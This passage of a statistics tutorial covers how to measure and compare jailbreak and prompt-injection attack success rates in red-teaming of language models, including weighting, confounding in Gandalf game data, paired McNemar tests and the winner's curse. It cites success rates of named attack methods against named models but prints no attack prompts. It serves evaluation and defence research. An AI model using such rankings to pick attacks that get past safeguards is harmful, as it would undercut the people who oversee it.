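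One reason to report the best rate is that attackers will use whatever works best. Maple and colleagues accept the best rate as a valid figure for an attacker who sticks to one configuration, but they argue that attackers can switch and that the best rate doesn't measure how hard the best configuration is to find. They compare an attack with a best rate of 80% and a VSM of 0.8 with one that has a best rate of 50% and a VSM of 0.2. Rearranging the VSM formula gives mean rates of 16% and 40%, so an attacker who picks settings blindly would do better with the second attack.

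The researchers conclude from the gaps that the configurations complement one another by succeeding on different requests. They do, but gaps this large would appear even if success with one template had no connection to success with another. At the largest number of rounds, the three PAIR templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests to Mistral-7B. If their successes were unrelated, all three would fail together on 0.47 × 0.45 × 0.31, or 7%, of requests, and union coverage would be 93%, slightly higher than the observed 88%. For Qwen3-0.6B, the same calculation gives 96%, against an observed 93%. The templates therefore overlap a little more than chance would predict, and there is no sign that each one specialises in its own kind of request.

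Some of the gap may also come from making more attempts. Every extra configuration gives the attacker another try at each request, and a second try with the same configuration might also have succeeded. The researchers ran each configuration only once per request, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from repeated attempts rather than from varying the configuration.

The VSM also depends heavily on which configurations it includes. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 configurations of bijection learning never succeeded, which lowers the mean. The six configurations that share the most effective value of one setting have success rates from 49% to 81%. Their mean is 66%, so the VSM for these six alone is 0.19 instead of 0.80. Union coverage barely changes, at 95% instead of 100%. Anyone can therefore raise an attack's VSM by adding settings that nobody would use, which is another form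 of the weighting problem. Maple and colleagues also ask researchers to list every configuration they tested with its success rate, and this list is more useful than the VSM.

Averages over quite different attacks hide even more. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 272 papers on prompt security and tested 20 attacks on 11 models with the same 100 harmful requests. Sixteen of the attacks work on models that outsiders can reach only by sending requests. Without added defences, those 16 attacks had an average success rate of 9.2% on Gemini 3 Flash and 11.0% on Claude Sonnet 4, so the two models look similar. But the most successful attack on each model reached 36% for Gemini 3 Flash and 68% for Claude Sonnet 4. With 100 requests, the Wilson intervals for these two rates are 27% to 46% and 58% to 76%, so the difference is too large to attribute to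 the choice of requests. GPT-5.2 had the lowest average, at 4.7%, but one attack reached 41.8%.

The average success rate across attacks can even be lower than the rate with no attack. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55% of the requests when the researchers sent them plainly, but to only 25% on average when they used an attack. The model often failed to follow the altered requests. Sending a plain request takes no skill, so the 25% average understates how often an unskilled user could get a harmful answer from this model.

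In the same paper, Hong and colleagues tested ABJAttack, which uses a second language model as a helper, against Qwen3-8B. Its success rates with four different helpers were 61%, 44%, 42% and 27%. An attacker who could use whichever helper worked for each request would have succeeded on 88%. The helpers with 44 and 42 successes had only 18 in common, which is again about what chance would produce, since 44% of 42 is 18.5. Two strategies with nearly identical success rates can therefore succeed on largely different requests even if neither is specialised.

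### A reversal between two systems

Unequal weights are most misleading when they differ between the systems being compared. The next table shows invented results for 25 attacks on each of two systems, X and Y, using strategies P and Q.

| System (invented data) | Strategy P | Strategy Q | Overall rate | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 3/5 (60%) | 2/20 (10%) | 5/25 (20%) | 35% |
| Y | 10/20 (50%) | 0/5 (0%) | 10/25 (40%) | 25% |

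Both strategies succeeded more often against X than against Y, yet X's overall attack success rate is half of Y's. This is because the testers used P, the much stronger strategy, for only five of their 25 attempts on X but for 20 of their 25 on Y. X's overall rate is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%, while Y's is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 0% = 40%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

This could easily happen in practice. The testers might attack X first, spreading their effort over strategies that turn out to be weak, and then use what they learned to attack Y. If Y is the new version of a product, the overall rate makes it look as if the update doubled the risk.

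Giving both strategies equal weight puts X at 35% and Y at 25%, which agrees with the separate comparisons. Any other weights would give the same ranking, as long as both systems used the same ones. If *w* is the weight on P, X's rate is 10% + *w* × 50% and Y's is *w* × 50%, so X is always 10 percentage points higher. The same holds for any number of strategies. If attacks succeed more often against one system on every strategy, its weighted average is also higher, because each strategy adds more to its average than to the other system's. Testers can therefore prevent this kind of reversal by deciding before they start how many attempts to make with each strategy, and using those numbers for every system.

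Reweighting doesn't make up for small samples, though, and two of the four cells here contain only five results each. The Wilson interval for X's 3/5 runs from 23% to 88%, and for Y's 0/5 from 0% to 43%. If one attempt with strategy Q had succeeded against Y, Y's rate on Q would have been 20%, higher than X's, and the equally weighted rates would have tied at 35%. If P had succeeded one time fewer against X, they would have tied at 25%. Identical systems could easily produce these results. If both had underlying rates of 50% on P and 10% on Q, there would be a 50% chance of P succeeding at least three times in five against X, and a 59% chance of all five Q attempts failing against Y.

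Equal weights also make the estimate less precise when the numbers of attempts are very unequal. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of a weighted average is

√( Σ *wᵢ*² × *rᵢ*(1 − *rᵢ*)/*nᵢ* ).

For system X, this is about 7 percentage points with the original weights and 11 with equal weights, because the five attempts with P now count for half the result. So the overall rates rank these results wrongly, but the corrected rates don't establish that Y is safer. The only reasonable conclusion is that the overall rates of 20% and 40% are no evidence that X is safer.

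### Who should set the weights

When one system does worse than another on every strategy, the choice of common weights affects the size of the gap but not its direction. Usually, though, each system has its own weak points. Suppose a third system, Z, failed 30% of the time against each strategy, and Y's true rates matched its observed rates of 50% for P and 0% for the other strategy. Z would then be safer than Y if P's weight were above 60% and less safe if it were below. More testing could not settle which system is safer overall, because the answer depends on how much someone decides each strategy matters.

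Equal weights are a sensible default, mainly because they keep the result from depending on the testers' habits. Hong and colleagues recommend something similar for testing defences with their collection of 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. Two sources supply 58% of the prompts, and another supplies only 34 prompts. A pooled success rate would mostly reflect the two large sources, so the researchers advise sampling the sources as evenly as possible, reporting results for each one, and taking an unweighted average.

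But the equally weighted average depends on how the testers divide attacks into strategies. If they had counted a slight variation of A as a sixth strategy in the invented run, and it had also succeeded four times in six, the average would have risen from 30% to 36%. A team that counts many variations of its favourite attack as separate strategies gives that attack more weight without meaning to.

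An alternative is to weight strategies by how often real attackers use them. This gives the expected success rate for current attacks, which helps a provider predict how many incidents it will see next month. It does not predict well what happens after a fix, because attackers move to strategies that still work. Another option is to weight by severity. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) treats all successful attacks as equally severe, but suggests that in practice one might give more weight to attacks that are more harmful or more likely.

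When a product reports a single score, its publisher decides for every reader how to combine the results. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether a model's refusals hold up under common adversarial techniques. The index averages refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones and gives refusals more weight, on the grounds that it covers harms almost everyone condemns. That reason is defensible, and the company is right to state it. Still, a model that often fails against one technique could get the same score as a model that occasionally fails against all of them, and a customer would need the rates for each technique to tell them apart.

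The person who will act on the result should choose how to weight the strategies, if possible before seeing the result. If that person is unknown, it is better to publish each strategy's success rate with its counts so that readers can apply their own weights.

### One method can carry a whole category

Researchers often group attacks into categories and compare the category averages. This adds another layer of weighting, because each average depends on which methods were tested and which category each was put in.

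Hong and colleagues found that comparisons between attack categories can reverse when one method is left out. On defended models that outsiders can reach only by sending requests, the category they call prompt transformation had an average success rate of 14.0%, compared with 11.8% for LLM-assisted search. The paper gives the difference as 2.3 percentage points. Without one method, CodeChameleon, prompt transformation fell 1.7 points behind. On open models, LLM-assisted search led the next category by 3.9 points, but fell 2.0 points behind without GPTFuzzer.

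In the paper, the five prompt transformation methods had success rates of 2.4%, 6.1%, 13.9%, 17.7% and 29.8%. Removing CodeChameleon, which had the highest rate, lowers the average from 14.0% to 10.0%.

This is a slightly unfair test of whether the categories differ, because it removes the strongest method from only one side. Removing the strongest method from both sides gives 10.0% for prompt transformation and 9.7% for LLM-assisted search. On open models, it gives 18.1% for LLM-assisted search and 16.8% for prompt transformation. Both original leaders stay ahead, but their leads of 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points are so small that they hardly matter. The researchers' broader conclusion that the categories have no stable ranking still holds.

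Each category average in the first comparison comes from about 15,000 responses, covering five methods, six models, five defences and 100 requests. More attempts would not have helped, because the comparison has too few methods. If we treat the five methods in each category as a sample of all the methods that might belong to it, the standard error of the difference between the categories is about 5.6 points, more than twice the difference itself. This is only a rough guide because the methods are not a random sample, but it shows how little five methods can establish about a category.

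Grouping strategies within a small run can also make one strategy's result look like a general finding. Someone might label A and B in the invented table "role-based" and the other three "technical", and report that role-based strategies succeed 50% of the time and technical ones 17%, though the gap depends mostly on strategy A.

### When attackers choose their own strategies

In the invented run, the testers applied every strategy to every objective, so the mix of easy and hard objectives was the same for all five strategies. Human attackers usually pick a strategy to suit the situation, and a strategy they save for hard cases will have a low success rate even if it is very good.

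The next table shows invented results for two strategies, F and G, against a weak defence and a strong one.

| Strategy (invented data) | Weak defence | Strong defence | Raw rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 48/80 (60%) | 1/20 (5%) | 49/100 (49%) | 32.5% |
| G | 16/20 (80%) | 16/80 (20%) | 32/100 (32%) | 50% |

G does better against both defences, but F has the higher raw rate because attackers used it mainly against the weak defence. Defence strength is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the choice of strategy and the chance of success. The arithmetic is the same as with systems X and Y, except that here the attackers, not the testers, chose the weights, and their reasons were connected with the outcome.

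Pfister and colleagues encountered this problem in data from Gandalf, an online game run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to get a language model to reveal a password. The game's levels have different defences. In one version, the researchers randomly assigned each player to one of three language models and one of three setups (a general chatbot, a summarising tool or a chatbot restricted to certain topics), and shuffled the order of the three middle levels. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in about five weeks.

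The randomisation allows a fair comparison of defences but not of attacks, because players chose their own attacks. The researchers used an automatic classifier to sort the attacks into nine categories, and they warn that the model, level and setup confound the raw success rates by category. In the general setup, for example, 89% of players solved the first level and 0.7% solved the last, so a category used mostly on the first level will look more effective than it is.

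Their solution is to estimate what they call the interventional attacker success rate:

IASR(*a*, *s*) = E[ *Y* | setup = *s*, do(attack category = *a*) ],

where *Y* is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. The "do" notation, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, refers to a hypothetical experiment in which someone makes the attacker use category *a*, instead of watching which category the attacker picks. Under the researchers' assumptions, one can estimate this from the game's data by covariate adjustment, which works in three steps:

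1. Within one setup, split the attacks by combination *d* of level and language model.
2. Calculate the success rate of category *a* within each combination.
3. Average these rates, weighting each combination by its share of all attacks in the setup, regardless of category.

The adjusted rate is Σ Pr(*d* | *s*) × Pr(success | *a*, *s*, *d*), summed over the combinations *d*. In the invented example, each defence faced 100 of the 200 attempts, so each has a weight of one half. F's adjusted rate is (60% + 5%)/2, or 32.5%, and G's is (80% + 20%)/2, or 50%.

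The adjusted rates in Gandalf differ considerably between setups. For a category called context override, the rate was about 0.5 in the summarising setup and 0.2 in the general one. An average over all setups would have hidden this difference.

Adjustment needs results in every cell, and even this large dataset lacked some. The researchers left out the last level because too few players reached it. In one category, they could adjust for the level but not for the language model. When they broke the results down by category, level and setup, some categories never appeared in some levels, so they set the confidence intervals for those combinations at 0% to 100%. A small red-team run with freely chosen strategies will have many such empty cells, and no formula can supply the missing results.

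The adjustment also covers only the confounders in the researchers' causal diagram, and player skill isn't one of them. Experienced players probably prefer different categories from beginners and write better attacks within each one. If so, some of a category's apparent strength comes from the skill of the people who use it. Players who reach later levels are also a selected group, since they had to beat the earlier ones.

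The analysis also uses only the last prompt each player sent on each level, so a player who fails twenty times and then succeeds contributes one success and no failures. Against GPT-3.5 with one of the middle defences in the general setup, 48% of sessions ended in success, but the successful players needed 21 attacks on average. Fewer than 5% of attempts therefore worked, even leaving out the players who gave up. The adjusted rates may still rank the categories sensibly, but they don't measure the chance that one attempt will work.

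Avoiding this problem in advance is much easier than correcting for it later. A team can apply every strategy to the same objectives, as in the invented run, or randomly assign a strategy to each objective. If experts need freedom to look for new failures, the team can record their work separately and leave it out when comparing the strategies' success rates.

### Success rates and shares of successes

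Reports sometimes break down the successful attacks by strategy, with statements such as "A accounted for 44% of successes". In the invented run this is true, since A had four of the nine successes. But it isn't A's success rate, which is 67%. The share divides by all the successes, and the rate divides by A's attempts:

share of successes for strategy *i* = (*nᵢ*/*N*) × *rᵢ* / overall rate.

When all strategies have the same number of attempts, each strategy's share of the successes is proportional to its success rate. Otherwise, a weak strategy can account for most of the successes because attackers use it a lot. In the results for system X, strategy Q succeeded in 10% of attempts but supplied two of the five successes. At the same rate, 60 attempts with Q would have supplied six of nine successes, or 67%. A reader might then have taken Q for the more dangerous strategy, even though P would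 still have been six times as likely to work on any given attempt.

In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained one language model to attack another and measured whether the attacks became more alike. At each checkpoint, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 objectives, or 208 in all. A program compared each successful attack with short descriptions of seven strategies and gave it the label of the closest one, or "Other" if none was close enough. The paper describes the attacker's range using each label's share of the successes and a measure of how evenly the successes are spread over the eight labels.

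The program labels only successful attacks, so the labels can't give a success rate for any strategy. Calculating one would also require the number of failed attacks that used the strategy. If a strategy's share of successful attacks grows during training, the attacker may be using it more often, it may be working better, or other strategies may be working less well.

A strategy's share of successes can fall while its number of successes rises. In Tava's training runs, the median success rate rose from about 4% in the first three updates to 40% in the last three. Suppose one strategy accounted for half of the successes at the start and a fifth at the end. Its successes would have risen from 2% of all attempts to 8%, about four times as many, but a chart of shares would show the strategy declining.

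Shares also depend on the number of successes, which may be small even when the number of attempts is not. At a success rate of 4%, a set of 208 attacks contains eight or nine successes. With nine, the Wilson interval for a share of 4/9 runs from 19% to 73%, and that is too narrow if several of the successes come from the same objective. A chart of shares should therefore give the number of successes for each column, and anyone comparing how well the strategies work should also ask for the number of failures.

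## Comparing two strategies on the same objectives

In the invented run, strategy A succeeded on four of the six objectives and strategy E on none. The Wilson intervals for their underlying rates are 30% to 90% and 0% to 39%. These intervals overlap between 30% and 39%, but the overlap doesn't imply that the run can't distinguish the two strategies.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle it

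If A and E had the same underlying rate, A would have had to do unusually well and E unusually badly in the same run. Both happening together is less likely than either happening alone, which a reader who only checks for overlap misses.

If two independent estimates have the same standard error, *s*, their 95% intervals stop overlapping when the estimates are 3.92*s* apart. But the standard error of the difference is √(*s*² + *s*²), or 1.41*s*, so a gap of 2.77*s* is already 1.96 standard errors from zero. Requiring that the intervals not overlap is therefore too strict a test. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings of statistics, gives an example in which intervals of 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, yet a test of the difference gives *p* = 0.03.

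The guide also gives two valid shortcuts. The difference is significant at the 5% level if the 95% intervals don't overlap, and it isn't if either interval contains the other strategy's observed rate. The intervals for A and E overlap, but neither contains the other strategy's observed rate, so determining significance requires analysing the difference itself.

### Why shared objectives make the data paired

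The two intervals also leave out which objectives each strategy succeeded on. The testers applied A and E to the same six objectives, so the results come in pairs. Both strategies are more likely to succeed on an easy objective, and subtracting one result from the other within each pair removes much of the effect of difficulty.

In language model evaluation, the advice to pair comes chiefly from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If *x*_A and *x*_B are the two strategies' chances of success on a given objective, Miller's formula for *n* objectives becomes

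variance of the difference, paired = variance, unpaired − 2 Cov(*x*_A, *x*_B)/*n*.

The covariance is positive when the same objectives are easy for both strategies, and pairing then gives a more precise comparison without extra attempts. In Miller's worked example, two models have evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5. Miller says pairing cuts the variance by a third, but this looks like a slip, because the formula gives a half.

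Pairing results by objective can make a difference between strategies much easier to detect. Suppose one strategy succeeds on 30 of 100 objectives, and another succeeds on the same 30 plus ten more. The Wilson intervals, 22% to 40% and 31% to 50%, overlap a good deal, and a standard unpaired test gives *p* = 0.14. But the second strategy won on all ten objectives where the results differed. If the strategies were equally good, that would be about as likely as ten heads in a row, and a paired test gives *p* = 0.002.

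Testing two strategies on the same objectives produces paired data, as when medical researchers examine each patient with two scanners. *Operating with Data*, a statistics guide for heart surgeons, recommends McNemar's test for such data because the chi-squared test and Fisher's exact test don't account for the pairing. McNemar's test uses the discordant pairs, which here are the objectives on which one strategy succeeds and the other fails.

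### Strategy A against strategy E

Fisher's and McNemar's tests both produce a *p*-value, the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one if the strategies had equal underlying rates. By convention, researchers call a difference significant if the *p*-value is 0.05 or less.

Fisher's test treats the twelve attempts as unrelated. If the strategies were equally good, the four successes could have fallen on any four of the twelve attempts, which gives C(12, 4) = 495 equally likely arrangements. All four belong to A in C(6, 4) = 15 of these, a probability of 0.030. Adding the 15 arrangements in which all four belong to E gives *p* = 30/495 = 0.061.

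McNemar's exact test sets aside objectives 5 and 6, where both strategies failed, because they don't favour either one. On each of the other four, exactly one strategy succeeded, and if the underlying rates were equal, it was equally likely to be A or E. With *b* discordant objectives in favour of one strategy and *c* in favour of the other, the two-sided *p*-value is

*p* = 2 × Σ C(*b* + *c*, *i*) / 2^(*b*+*c*), summed over *i* from 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c*.

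Here *b* is 4 and *c* is 0, so *p* = 2 × 1/16 = 0.125.

The mid-p version of the test counts only half the probability of the observed result, plus the full probability of anything more extreme. In this case, that halves the *p*-value to 0.0625. The adjustment corrects a fault in the exact test, which is too cautious. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often each version would declare a difference when none existed, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level may do this up to 5% of the time. The exact test never did it more than 3.7% of the time, so it also misses more real differences than necessary. The mid-p test came closer to 5% but never exceeded it. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p test and advise against ever using the exact test.

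Their scenarios start at ten pairs, but the same calculation for six shows that the mid-p test gives a false alarm at most 3.9% of the time. The older normal-curve version of McNemar's test, which Fagerland and colleagues also accept, gives one up to 6.5% of the time. It would therefore be unwise to rely on its *p* = 0.046 for A and E.

An interval for the difference is more informative than a *p*-value, because it shows how large the difference might be. Robert Newcombe's method builds one from the two Wilson intervals. Writing *p*, *l* and *u* for each strategy's observed rate and its lower and upper Wilson limits, the limits for the difference are

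lower = (*p*_A − *p*_E) − √( (*p*_A − *l*_A)² + (*u*_E − *p*_E)² ),

upper = (*p*_A − *p*_E) + √( (*u*_A − *p*_A)² + (*p*_E − *l*_E)² ).

*Improved Confidence Intervals for the Youden Index*, a paper on diagnostic tests, uses the same construction under the name "square-and-add". For A and E, the lower limit is 66.7 − √(36.7² + 39.0²), or 13 percentage points, and the upper limit is 90. Newcombe compared eleven methods, mainly on samples of 5 to 50. He found that this method had better coverage than any simple method, according to *Statistical Methods in Recent HIV Noninferiority Trials*. Miller's paired formula gives 25 to 108 points for the same pair, although a difference cannot exceed 100. The formula relies on the normal approximation, which Bowyer and colleagues found unreliable for small samples.

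Finally, a Bayesian analysis gives the probability that A's underlying rate is higher than E's. With independent uniform priors, A's posterior is Beta(5, 3) and E's is Beta(1, 7). A draw from E's posterior exceeds a draw from A's with probability 105/10,010, or about 1%, so the probability that A's rate is higher is about 99%.

### Why the methods disagree

The same twelve results have now produced two *p*-values just above 0.05, one well above it, an interval that excludes zero by 13 points, and a probability of 99%. Methods that make the same assumption about pairing would nearly agree if there were hundreds of objectives, but with only six, the details of each method affect the result.

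Fisher's test treats the total number of successes as fixed. With four successes in twelve attempts, the most lopsided split is four to none, so 0.061 is the lowest *p*-value the test could have produced. An exact unpaired test that fixes only the six attempts per strategy and lets the total vary gives about 0.021. Most of the conflict between Fisher's test and Newcombe's interval comes from fixing the total.

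McNemar's exact test similarly treats the number of discordant objectives as fixed, and with four of them its p-value can't go below 0.125. The exact unconditional test also allows for the other numbers of discordant objectives that six pairs might have produced, and it gives a p-value of 0.065. Fagerland and colleagues rate this test slightly above the mid-p test but consider it much harder to compute.

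Fisher's test, Newcombe's interval and the 99% all assume that A's result on an objective is unrelated to E's. The run can't show whether this is true, because E failed every time. A paired version of Newcombe's interval adjusts for the correlation between the strategies. But as *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* explains, it sets the correlation to zero when either strategy has no successes or no failures, so the interval for A and E stays at 13 to 90 points.

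The Bayesian analysis can also account for pairing. Each objective has four possible outcomes: both strategies succeed, only A does, only E does, or neither does. If the prior treats every combination of probabilities for these outcomes as equally likely, the probability that A has the higher success rate is 31/32, or 97%. The remaining 3.1% is exactly half the mid-p value of 0.0625, and under this prior the same relationship holds whatever the counts. The mid-p test and the paired Bayesian analysis therefore agree about the evidence. Their figures differ by a factor of two because the *p*-value counts both directions and the posterior probability counts only one.

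The 99% also depends on the uniform priors, and an analyst who expected most strategies to have similar rates would get a lower figure.

The run seems to give fairly strong evidence that A works better than E, but very little information about how much better. Whether a *p*-value falls just above or just below 0.05 adds almost nothing to this. Choosing the method before seeing the results does matter, because otherwise the testers can pick whichever answer they like. A and E are also the best and worst of five strategies, which makes the contrast look stronger than it is.

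### When the weaker strategy wins an objective

Strategy C succeeded only on objective 5, where A failed. That is just one more success than E had, but it weakens the case for A in two ways. It narrows the gap between the success rates and shows that A isn't better on every objective.

A won four of the five discordant objectives and C won one. If the strategies were equally good, the chance of C winning at most one of the five would be (1 + 5)/32, or 0.1875, and doubling it gives *p* = 0.375. The comparison of A with E gave *p* = 0.125.

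| Method | A against E | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 0.061 | 0.24 |
| McNemar's exact test | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| McNemar's mid-p test | 0.0625 | 0.22 |
| Newcombe interval, independent | 13 to 90 points | −4 to 77 points |
| Newcombe interval, paired | 13 to 90 points | −19 to 84 points |
| Probability that A's rate is higher, independent priors | 99% | 95% |
| Probability that A's rate is higher, paired | 97% | 89% |

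For A and C, the paired interval is wider than the independent one. The two strategies never succeeded on the same objective, so their results are negatively correlated (−0.63), and the covariance term in Miller's formula increases the variance instead of reducing it. Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even for unrelated models, which is plausible when two models answer the same exam questions. That assumption is less safe for two attack strategies, because one may work precisely where the other doesn't. Pairing is still right when the correlation is negative, because ignoring it would make the comparison look more precise than it is.

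### The smallest *p*-value a run can reach

McNemar's exact test gives its lowest *p*-value when every discordant objective favours the same strategy. With *d* discordant objectives, that value is

2 × (1/2)^*d* = 1/2^(*d*−1).

The smallest two-sided p-value an exact McNemar test can give is 0.5 with two discordant objectives (those on which only one strategy succeeds), 0.125 with four, 0.0625 with five and 0.031 with six. A run with five objectives therefore can't show a significant difference at the 0.05 level, even if one strategy succeeds on all five and the other on none. A run with six can show one only if one strategy succeeds on all six and the other on none.

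In the invented run, every strategy failed on objective 6, so no pair of strategies has more than five discordant objectives, and no comparison in the table could have reached significance. A and B differ only on objectives 3 and 4, so the lowest possible p-value for that comparison is 0.5, which is what they get. It would be misleading to report that "no significant differences were found" without mentioning that the test could not have found any.

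Larger runs can reach significance despite some contrary results, but each one raises the number of favourable results needed. If one discordant objective goes the other way, the exact test needs eight in favour to get *p* below 0.05. With two contrary objectives it needs ten, and with three it needs twelve. When all the discordant objectives agree, the mid-p test gives half the exact test's *p*-value, so five are enough (*p* = 0.031).

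### How many objectives a comparison takes

Power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, illustrate it with a case where 65% of people prefer one chatbot to another. A survey of 100 people would find a significant preference more than 80% of the time, which meets the usual target of 80% power, but a survey of 25 would do so only about 30% of the time.

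Suppose A's underlying success rate is two thirds and E never works. With six objectives, the exact McNemar test detects the difference only if A succeeds on all six, which has a probability of (2/3)⁶, or 9%. With eleven objectives, six successes are still enough, so the power rises to 88%.

Low power also distorts significant differences. Card and colleagues warn that significant results from small experiments tend to exaggerate the true effect and sometimes reverse its direction. With six objectives, the exact McNemar test gives a significant result only when one strategy succeeds on all six and the other on none, so every significant difference will be a gap of 100 percentage points, whatever the true gap is.

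Most comparisons that matter in practice involve smaller gaps than that. For two strategies with underlying rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and unrelated results, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × ( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. To tell 30% from 50%, this gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.25)/0.04, or about 90 results per strategy.

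If both strategies are run on the same objectives, the number of objectives needed depends on the share that are discordant, meaning that only one strategy succeeds. This share is at least 20%, the difference between the success rates, and is exactly that if the stronger strategy succeeds everywhere the weaker one does. It is 50% if the strategies' successes are unrelated, and 80% if they never succeed on the same objective. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives 50% as the upper limit, which is reasonable for two diagnostic tests for the same disease, but strategies like A and C can exceed the corresponding limit for their rates. The next table uses the standard sample-size formula for McNemar's test.

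| Discordant share, for rates of 30% and 50% | Objectives needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 20% (successes overlap as much as possible) | 37 |
| 30% | 57 |
| 50% (successes unrelated) | 96 |
| 80% (successes never overlap) | 155 |

The formula gives 96 rather than 90 for unrelated results because it bases the significance threshold on the variation expected if both strategies had equal success rates. Pairing can lower or raise the number of objectives needed by more than half, depending on the discordant share. Testers rarely know this share in advance, but they can estimate it roughly from a pilot run. Without a pilot, planning for unrelated results is a sensible compromise.

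### Unpaired tests in current practice

Many evaluations still collect paired data but analyse it as if it were unpaired. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (August 2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy audited six defences that examine or alter prompts before a model answers them. For most of these defences, they sent the same 100 jailbreak prompts to each of six models with and without the defence, and compared the success rates using chi-squared tests. They state that these tests "treat prompts as independent and are therefore unpaired".

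Their most striking result involves SmoothLLM, a defence that makes random changes to several copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on the answers. On Microsoft's Phi-4, the success rate rose from 24% without the defence to 38% with it (*p* about 0.03). The two totals don't show how many prompts changed in each direction. At one extreme, 14 prompts changed from failure to success and none changed back, and the exact McNemar test would give *p* = 0.0001. At the other, all 24 prompts that worked without the defence failed with it while 38 others began to work, and *p* would be about 0.10.

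If a prompt's success with the defence were independent of its success without it, about 44 prompts would be discordant, and a paired test would give nearly the same result as the unpaired one. But a prompt that works on the bare model is probably more likely than average to work on the defended one too. There are therefore probably fewer discordant prompts, and the evidence is probably stronger than Pratap and colleagues' unpaired test indicates.

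The same caution may have hidden other effects. On IBM's Granite 4.1, SmoothLLM lowered the success rate from 56% to 49%, which Pratap and colleagues call not significant (*p* of about 0.32). If seven prompts stopped working and no new ones started, the exact McNemar test would give a *p* of 0.016. The researchers say they have released their records, so others should be able to count the prompts whose outcome changed.

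Such records often aren't available. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a software library that runs paired tests on results for individual questions. However, Chandrahas had to use unpaired tests to re-examine nine models' published scores on a test of 14,042 questions, because only the totals were public. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. Chandrahas notes that a paired analysis would probably have found fewer non-significant gaps. The library uses McNemar's exact test for fewer than 25 discordant pairs and a continuity-corrected version for larger numbers, but Fagerland and colleagues advise against both.

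### What it takes to call two strategies equal

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two strategies are equally effective. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains that a large *p*-value only means that the data would not be unusual if there were no difference, and that the data might be just as compatible with a large difference. Several non-significant results don't show that the strategies are equally effective either. In the guide's example, five studies that each have *p* = 0.10 together give *p* = 0.01 in favour of an effect.

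In the invented run, strategies B and D both succeeded on two of the six objectives. Each succeeded on one objective where the other failed, so McNemar's exact test gives *p* = 1. But the paired Newcombe interval for the difference in success rates runs from −38 to 38 percentage points, so B might still have an underlying rate of 50% and D one of 20%, or the other way round.

To claim equivalence, testers must decide how large a difference they are willing to ignore, for example 10 percentage points. This margin should depend on how the result will be used. Ten points might be acceptable for strategies that succeed half the time, but far too large for strategies that rarely succeed. Testers can claim equivalence only if the entire interval for the difference lies within the margin, here between −10 and 10 points.

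Showing that two strategies have similar success rates takes far more data than finding a sizeable difference. If B and D both had underlying rates of one third and their results were unrelated, you would need about 470 results per strategy for an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval for the difference falls within 10 points of zero. Analysts often use a 90% interval instead, which allows a 5% error at each end and reduces the number to about 380. Pairing the results by objective reduces it further if the two strategies tend to succeed on the same objectives.

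A team that has changed a system may only want to show that attacks don't succeed much more often than before. Medical researchers call this non-inferiority, and it requires only that the upper limit of the interval for the increase in success rate stay below the margin. With six objectives and no successes against either version, Newcombe's upper limit is still 39 percentage points.

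## Picking out the best and worst of many strategies

A and E stand out in the invented table because of their results, and nobody chose them for comparison beforehand. In any run, one strategy comes first and another last, even if all of them are equally good, so the gap between them means little without knowing how large a gap luck would produce.

### What luck alone produces

Suppose all five strategies had an underlying rate of 30% and six independent results each. A strategy that someone had named in advance would score 4/6 or better in 7.0% of runs. But five strategies have the chance to do it, and at least one of them would succeed in

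1 − (1 − 0.0705)⁵ = 31%

of runs. A score of 0/6 is even more common. Each strategy would fail every time in 11.8% of runs, and at least one of the five would in 47%. About one run in eight would contain both a 4/6 or better and a 0/6, and in 15% of runs the best and worst strategies would be at least four successes apart, as A and E are.

The chances grow with the number of strategies. With twenty equally good strategies, at least one would reach 4/6 in 77% of runs.

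### Why the leader tends to fall on a retest

An observed rate is the underlying rate plus some luck, good or bad. Choosing the highest observed rate favours strategies that had good luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next run. If all five underlying rates were 30%, the leader would average 52% in the first run and the last-placed strategy would average 10%, but both would average 30% in the second.

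Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, point out that it also invalidates the usual measures of uncertainty for the winner. A 95% interval contains the true success rate about 95% of the time for a strategy named in advance, but not for whichever strategy comes top. One simple fix is to calculate 99% intervals for all five strategies. The chance that any of the five misses its true rate is then at most about 5%, so the leader's interval also misses at most about 5% of the time. A's Wilson interval widens from 30%–90% to 23%–93%.

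The curse can mean two different things, which Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate in a study of commercial experiments. Suppose A's underlying rate is 45% and D is really the best strategy, at 50%. A's observed 67% then overstates A's own rate by 22 percentage points, and the best available rate by 17. The remaining 5 points are the regret, which is what an attacker loses by choosing A instead of D. The same identity holds for any set of rates:

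error about the chosen strategy − error about the best strategy = regret.

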